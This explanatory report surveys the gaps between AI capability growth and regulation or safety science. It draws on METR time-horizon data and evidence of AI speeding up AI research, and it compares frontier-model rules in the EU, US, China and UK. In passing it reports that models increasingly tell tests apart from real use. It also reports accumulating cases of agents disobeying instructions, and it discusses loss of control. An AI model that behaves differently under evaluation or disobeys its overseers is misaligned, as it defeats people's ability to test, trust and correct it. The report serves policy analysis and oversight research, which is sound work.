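# Gaps in regulation and safety science ahead of superhuman AI

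## What would it mean to be unprepared for superhuman AI?

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that does most intellectual work better than people can. Whether the world is ready for it depends partly on regulation, which determines which public bodies would learn of a dangerous system and what they could legally do about it. It also depends on science, because officials deciding whether a system is safe need someone who can find out. A number of prominent computer scientists hold that regulation and safety science are both falling behind, and that the gap between what AI can do and what anyone can check or control is growing. Critics answer that the alarm is premature, or that the proposed remedies would do more harm than the danger.

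### Three meanings of "superhuman"

The word "superhuman" covers very different systems. Some AI systems already outperform humans in a single field. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) lists strategy games and predicting how proteins fold. Parts of software security may now belong on the list. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), set up by the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, reports that in spring 2026 AI models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system reputed to be one of the most secure in the world. According to the panel, they also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting anything.

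When no field is named, "superhuman AI" means a system that outperforms the best human experts at most cognitive work. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than all humans, individually or together. Bengio and colleagues saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level. They pointed out that AI systems can act faster than people and absorb more knowledge, and that a company can copy them by the million. These advantages might make the step from superhuman AI to superintelligence short, though they don't prove that it will be.

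These differences affect how well people can check an AI's work. When a model excels at one thing, such as finding software flaws, human specialists can still confirm that each flaw is real. With superhuman AI, people able to check the answers start to run out in most fields at once. With superintelligence, it is an open question whether human checking would work at all. Nobody can say which of these to expect in the near term, if that means by about 2030. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, considered it plausible that progress up to then would stall, keep its recent pace or speed up dramatically.

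### How developers make a frontier model and put it to use

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, starts as a large network of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images and other data through the network and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data well. According to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good work and rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify, such as code that runs. Engineers don't specify what the model will be able to do, so developers have to test it to find out,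 and they cannot always predict the results.

Internal deployment means a developer uses a finished model inside the company before anyone else sees it. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, and outsiders know little about them. Release means letting others use the model, usually through an online service that the developer can monitor, change or switch off. Some developers publish the weights instead, and after that nobody can recall the model.

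Much of the present concern is about agents, which are models that developers have connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a command line so that they can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still decides whether to act on it, but an agent may act on a bad decision before anyone has reviewed it.

Developers look for dangerous abilities using evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Many tie the results to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, that are meant to trigger stronger safeguards. For example, a company might promise to restrict access to a model if it can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated documents with commitments like this in 2025. The documents differ in which risks they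 cover, where they set the thresholds, and what happens when a model reaches one.

Rules that apply only once a model is released to the public miss dangers that arise earlier. A model that can break into computer networks can do so from the developer's own machines months before release, and a thief can copy its weights before then too. In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues wrote that one of the main limits of what governments had done so far was that it left out systems still in research and development.

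### From noticing to acting

A government is prepared for a danger if it can notice it, judge it, decide with legal authority what to do, and act before the harm is done. It needs all four abilities. An official who fully understands a danger but has no power to intervene is not much better placed than one who has never heard of it, and a minister with every necessary power who hears of it a month late may also be unable to prevent the harm.

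In 2026, testing showed that some AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos, were very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Their developers held back general release and gave access to a selected group of organisations, which would use the models to find and repair weaknesses. The account by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions no public authority at any of these steps. The outcome may well have been good, but it depended on companies choosing to look for the risk and then choosing to be cautious. The panel also observes that developers set their own thresholds for such risks, without standardised evaluation or outside verification.

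Researchers have to measure what a model can do, predict how it will behave in untested conditions, and use both to give assurance that the risk stays below some limit. Measurement is the most advanced of the three, but it is better at confirming that a model has an ability than at ruling one out. A model that fails to break into a test network might still succeed with a different prompt, an extra tool or further training. Bengio and colleagues concluded in *Science* that any decision that relies on a model lacking a dangerous ability needs a large safety margin.

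Prediction and assurance are in a worse state. The 2026 safety report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the poor match between a system's test results before release and its behaviour in the world. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable guarantees that an AI system will avoid a specified harmful behaviour.

### An aircraft and a model

Aircraft certification is a useful comparison for the task of judging a new AI model. An official who certifies a new aircraft works from a design that engineers drew up part by part. Engineers can use physics to calculate the loads the wing must bear, then test on a rig whether it bears them and meets the figure set in the rules. If the wing falls short, the aircraft may not carry passengers. Much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer, which must provide it to the certifier. Bengio and colleagues noted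 in *Science* that aviation is one of the industries in which companies make safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

An official judging whether a new AI model is safe has no design to read that would explain its behavior. The model consists of billions or trillions of weights, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. The official also has no numerical safety standard to apply, since nobody knows how to express "will not deceive its users" as a failure rate that a laboratory could confirm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models and that, apart from some mandatory disclosures, government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that without independent assessment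 of the kind found in aeronautics and pharmaceuticals, assurance depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

Small changes made to a model after testing can also matter. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

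### How each gap keeps the other open

A law restricting dangerous AI models has to define which models are dangerous. Because there is no trusted test of danger, some current regulations rely instead on the amount of computing power used in training. That measure may be becoming less reliable. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers now get better results by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, and a threshold based on training compute does not account for this improvement.

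Weak legal powers in turn hold back safety science. Researchers can look for deception by training a smaller program to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether the model is being honest. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, outsiders can do this for a closed model only if trusted evaluators get deeper access than they have now. How fast such methods improve outside the companies therefore depends partly on who has a legal right to that access.

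Even if an evaluator proved beyond doubt that a model had crossed a threshold, the developer could still release it unless a law required it to act on that finding. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable.

### Ready to govern or ready to adopt

Governments also use "AI readiness" to mean a country's ability to put AI to use, and several published indices mainly measure this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI distinguishes adoption from governance capacity. Adoption means working AI into firms, schools and clinics, and it depends on skills, data, infrastructure and a willingness to reorganise work. Governance capacity is the ability to understand, guide and regulate AI. A rich country can adopt AI without having the capacity to govern it. The panel writes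 that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow the technology and adapt their rules to it. It also cites a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

Successfully adopting AI can leave a country more exposed. When hospitals, banks and schools all rely on the same few models, one fault can affect all of them at once. Bengio and colleagues discuss this danger in the safety report. But adoption can also help protect a country, because defence against AI-assisted hacking depends partly on defenders using AI too.

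### How firmly experts make the claim

The *Science* paper said with little hedging that safety research was lagging and that governments lacked the mechanisms and institutions to prevent misuse and recklessness. Its 25 authors included leading computer scientists, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio and colleagues cited estimates that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and governments to prepare to license or halt the most capable systems. They wrote that the possibility of systems outperforming people across many critical domains "within the current decade or the next" should be taken seriously. They were less cautious in asserting that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation",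 and they gave no calculation to support it. The paper is now dated in one respect, because it described AI systems with limited autonomy.

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The second edition, published in February 2026 with contributions from over 100 experts, makes no policy recommendations. It reports that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use, and that most risk management remains voluntary. Policymakers therefore face a dilemma between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long. Yet Bengio and colleagues also write that AI systems are generally becoming more reliable and secure, that some obstacles have eased, and that systems at the time lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently. That judgement rests on evidence published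 before December 2025, so it predates the security findings of spring 2026.

The July 2026 preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closer to the tone of 2024. The panel states in a heading that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. It writes that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will obey instructions, that cases of disobedience are accumulating, and that present oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of agents. It also calls the shortage of timely evidence serious but not insurmountable, and says that most of the instruments governments need already exist. The findings represent a broad consensus, though no member has to endorse every point.

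The publicity for the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was starker than the report itself. The UN's web page for the report gives as the central warning that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities" and does not mention the instruments already available. At the launch, the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to a Reuters story that The Straits Times ran under the headline *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. His statement is about the lack of a guarantee, though it is easy to misread as a forecast of catastrophe.

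The three documents share several contributors, so they are not independent sources. Bengio was the first author of the *Science* paper, chaired the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao signed the paper and then served as senior advisers to the safety report. Two other advisers to that report, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, sit on the panel. But more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the safety report, and the panel's 40 members include scientists from the United States, China and Russia. The documents' agreement that testing lags behind is therefore stronger evidence than repetition by the same few authors would be.

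The shared view that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to govern them remains a judgement, because researchers have measured the first, at least roughly, but not the second. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months. No comparable curve exists for the ability to govern AI, and the panel itself describes that capacity as undermeasured.

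## How much time do governments and researchers have?

Legislatures at least keep dated records. Comparing those dates with the growth in AI capabilities gives a rough idea of how far AI might advance before a law takes effect.

### How fast the time horizon is growing

The most widely used measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR gives a model a large set of software tasks, records how long each task took human experts, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

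The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so people describe its pace by a doubling time. Estimates of the doubling time differ mostly because they cover different years. METR finds a doubling about every 7 months over its whole series, which starts in 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, also reports 131 days (a little over 4 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found about 4 months, using the 80% horizon. The 89-day figure covers the shortest period, and it is probably a little too short because METR made a correction in March that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

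The fastest pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 because of how companies had been allocating computing power to reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. A company that uses little computing power for reinforcement learning can easily multiply the amount, but only until it takes up a large share of the computing budget.

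*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with a new test suite that has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a story in MIT Technology Review, reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks needing judgment than at coding.

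### How long laws take

| Law | Proposed | Adopted or signed | In effect | Proposal to effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act: enforcement powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 | Over 5 years |
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | Over 6½ and over 7 years |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | About 1 year |
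| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | Nearly 2 years |
| Draft SAFE AI Act (United States) | Still a draft | – | Most duties 18 months after enactment | At least 18 months |

Illinois passed another state law, SB 315, in early 2026, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. States passed their laws quickly partly because the laws require less. SB 53 mainly requires a few large developers to disclose information, while the EU's AI Act covers products across the economy. An amending law of 2026 also postponed the EU's high-risk duties, which were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027.

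Legislating earlier also has a drawback, because people cannot easily foresee a technology's effects until it is in wide use. By then, it is hard to control. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei gives it as a reason why Anthropic backed only transparency laws in 2025. He now wants binding tests and thinks governments' early steps are at least a year behind the technology.

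A law can also take effect without being enforced. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European specialists in mid-2024 and found a consensus that whether AI regulation lasts will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical detail.

### What 18 months of growth amounts to

A horizon that starts at H and doubles every d months reaches H × 2^(t/d) after t months. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. As an example, the table projects that horizon over the 18-month delay in the draft SAFE AI Act, counting 40 hours as a working week.

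| Doubling time | Growth over 18 months | A 12-hour horizon becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | About 6-fold | 71 hours, or nearly 2 working weeks |
| 4 months | About 23-fold | 270 hours, or nearly 7 working weeks |
| 89 days | About 70-fold | 850 hours, or about 5 working months |

The starting point is very uncertain too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. That is a factor of 12, as large as the difference between the slowest and fastest growth in the table. The doubling time looks more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

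Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that for tasks that take a human between about 2 and 30 minutes, length has little to do with how hard the task is for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, and a trend line that crosses the 2-to-30-minute range will exaggerate the gain in ability.

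### Why a long horizon isn't superhuman AI

A model with a five-month horizon on METR's suite might not be able to replace an employee for five months. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few tasks severely penalize a mistake or require careful use of a scarce resource.

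AI is also much less reliable than the headline figures suggest. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but its 80% horizon at about 4 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI to calculate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer. Some of this gap was expected, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may do the same task up to ten times faster. Naam attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real work.

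However, growth on real work is also rapid at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. At that modest level of success, the horizon on OpenAI's own work more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had started handing over easier tasks. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success. So agents are taking on longer tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at them, and people still have to check their work.

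### Fast and slow forecasts

Some people who study AI risk expect decisive changes within a year or so. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project and lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. Mother Jones calls the shortest of these timescales an outlier even among people worried about these risks, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

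The companies' forecasts are a little slower. Amodei thinks that if current trends continue for another year or two, they will probably produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell the technology, which is a reason to treat their forecasts with some caution, but they also have far more evidence about unreleased models than outsiders do.

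The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050, or 2047 among forecasters with strong track records. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. The July 2026 estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

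Much of the gap between the forecasts exists because they are about different things. OpenAI's target is a system that does AI research. The institute's panel was asked when a system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which includes much work that nobody can score automatically. OpenAI could therefore meet its target in 2028 and the panel could still be right about 2050. The four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates also comes entirely from a change of definition.

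Some of the disagreement is about the technology, though. The philosopher Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doesn't believe that large language models can lead to human-level intelligence, so in his view extending their trend line is a poor way to predict when it will arrive.

Recent forecasts of test results have tended to be too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below 40 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Forecasts of practical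 use, by contrast, have been too high. Naam estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of real tasks that AI can handle by a factor of more than 100.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Progress would be faster than every trend line above indicates if AI had begun to accelerate AI research. A developer's best model writes code and runs experiments, so the next model arrives sooner. That model takes over more of the work, and its successor arrives sooner still. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. Progress keeps accelerating only if each model's extra help outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements and nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, limits the pace.

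The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that the pace had about doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

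If progress has doubled in pace, an 18-month legal delay now spans about as much progress as three years did before. Employees reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls, they said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, though METR treated this as very weak evidence. The two figures are compatible because the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall pace. If AI made 55% of a company's research 12 times faster and didn't change the rest, the research as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

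METR also has older evidence from controlled trials with software developers. AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says newer models appear to speed them up materially. METR now considers the trial method unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up.

The evidence for a doubling has several weaknesses. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals as well as advancing the frontier. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, independent benchmarking by the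 research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. But Epoch's data covered public models, and Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when one includes internal models.

Saying "twice as fast" also requires a point on the index to mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis, in an August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another. If he is right, the direction of METR's finding may still hold, but the factor of two means little.

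The claim that AI is the main cause is the hardest to check. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only one of those inputs, training compute. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

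Whether the loop strengthens depends a good deal on research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth running. Fist and colleagues cite a project in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open safety problem by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers given similar time. The models in that project had a score to optimise. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. These results are evidence that AI can speed up research that people direct, but not yet that it can direct research itself.

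METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. Fist and colleagues point out that full automation might only sustain the current trend if chips run short or improvements become harder to find.

### What each view would justify doing now

If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, laws not yet introduced will probably come too late. A bill introduced in January 2027 that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect in about January 2028, two months before OpenAI's target date. On the AI Act's timetable, its enforcement powers would begin in spring 2032. The fast view therefore justifies relying on powers governments already have and on commitments companies can make at once. It is also the strongest argument for slowing development directly. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano wants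 a pause until alignment and security are much better.

If the panel's median estimate of 2050 is right, governments have time to train staff, pay for years of safety research and watch how the risks develop before writing detailed rules. A pause now would then be hard to justify, because it would delay medical and economic benefits in order to avert a danger decades away.

Since nobody knows which view is right, Mowshowitz wants plans that could cope with superintelligence in 2027 and still make sense if it doesn't come. Fist and colleagues similarly favour policies that would be worth having even if automated research poses little danger, such as defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, incident reporting, and a larger budget for the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026).

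Fist and colleagues propose making stronger measures conditional. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and a developer that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. Lawmaking is slow, and this approach would let legislators finish it before anyone knows when the danger will arrive, but it requires a threshold that people can agree a model has crossed.

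Anthropic has a threshold for the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In August 2026 the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. After seeing the internal data, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

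## What can governments require or forbid today?

Most laws on frontier models govern what developers must disclose and what they may release. The European Union can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and China vets many AI services before the public may use them. California can fine a company for breaking its own published safety plan, but cannot keep the company's model off the market. No US federal statute sets safety duties for frontier models, so developers follow the federal arrangements voluntarily.

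### The rules side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model.

| Regime | Who is covered? | What must be disclosed? | Is outside testing compulsory? | Can an authority stop a release? | Do the rules reach internal deployment and training? | What is the penalty? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
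| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documents, a summary of training data, serious incidents | Not under the Act; usually under the voluntary Code | Yes | Partly, if the model is meant for the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents | No | No | Disclosure of risks only | Up to $1 million per violation |
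| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, plus registration with the state | No | No | Disclosure of risks only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | A security assessment and details of the algorithm, filed with the regulator | In practice, for services that could sway public opinion | Yes | No | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
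| United Kingdom | Nobody, as a frontier developer | Nothing specific to frontier models | No | No frontier-specific power | No | None |
| US federal order and accord | Companies that take part | What they agree to share | No | No | Only through voluntary promises | None |

### Europe can withdraw a model from sale

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as one unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise, and the Commission can add smaller models. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

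The Act leaves the method open, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 specifies much of it. A company that signs the Code promises to write a safety framework and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. It also promises to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

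Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that ignores such a request, up to a maximum of €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

All of these rules depend on a model being sold, or intended for sale, in Europe. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on sale. The Code narrows that exemption, because signatories agree to assess risks throughout the development of a model they intend to sell. But a company that trained a model in California and used it only for its own research would be largely out of the Commission's reach.

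### American states enforce companies' own promises

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to follow it. California's attorney general can therefore enforce promises that were previously voluntary. But the law doesn't set a minimum standard for the framework, so a company can comply by following a weak one. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars developing a model.

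California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must regularly send the state summaries of such risks from their internal use of models. California therefore learns a little about models that only their developers can use, but it has no power to restrict them.

New York came closer to restricting which models developers can release. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The sponsors of a federal bill also treat Illinois' SB 315 as a closely related statute.

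Two more California bills, as introduced in 2025, concerned the people who check AI systems, and neither would have given the state a way to stop a model. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and a certified developer would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injuries its model caused.

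CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus forming around safety frameworks that companies write and publish. The states have taken this approach, and the EU's Code also starts from a framework written by the developer. Unlike the states, the EU can act when it finds the framework inadequate.

### China vets services and Britain asks politely

China has the clearest system of approval before release. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials also test the model with their own questions before the service opens to the public. They check mostly for political and other forbidden content, so passing these tests is weak evidence that a model couldn't help an attacker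 or evade control.

China's rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese company could therefore run a powerful model internally without going through the process the rules require. China's official safety guidance discusses loss of control, but it isn't binding.

The UK has no law specific to frontier models. The government announced in 2024 that it would place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but only if developers agree, and it cannot demand access or block a release.

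### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The three bodies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

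Under that framework, the government can access such a model for up to 30 days before its public release. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The order's mandatory directives require civilian agencies to adopt defensive AI tools, but don't bind AI developers.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord could lead to future regulation but relies mainly on measures such as internal and external auditors.

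The White House and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and the companies are to announce a process to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

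The White House statement mentions no penalty for missing a date. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, might bring a deception case against a company that lied publicly about its controls, but the case would punish the false statement without stopping the model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argues that no company can be expected to hold to voluntary limits for long. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he calls this a collective action problem, in which a company that puts safety first risks falling behind those that don't.

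### Does a federal official have to approve a release?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) implied in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the US government can already require approval before release. They wrote that a new bill requiring this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

The June order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). A developer can decline to take part, or take part and release its model after officials object, without breaching the order.

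The order may work differently in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form but backed by classified benchmarks and a review window that the government manages. A company that wants federal contracts or good relations with the White House may wait until officials are satisfied. If every leading developer did this, the review would work much like an approval. But the published terms establish only that officials may see a model early, not that they can veto its release, and it is unclear whether anyone in government has ever held one back. A case in which officials objected to a release would reveal more about their power than the order's wording does, especially if the developer went ahead anyway.

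### Four proposals for a federal law

Three bills would give the Commerce Department a new AI regulator and a power to block dangerous models. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act in the week before Hashim and colleagues wrote. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft in Congress. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, centred on testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

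| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks the models? | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
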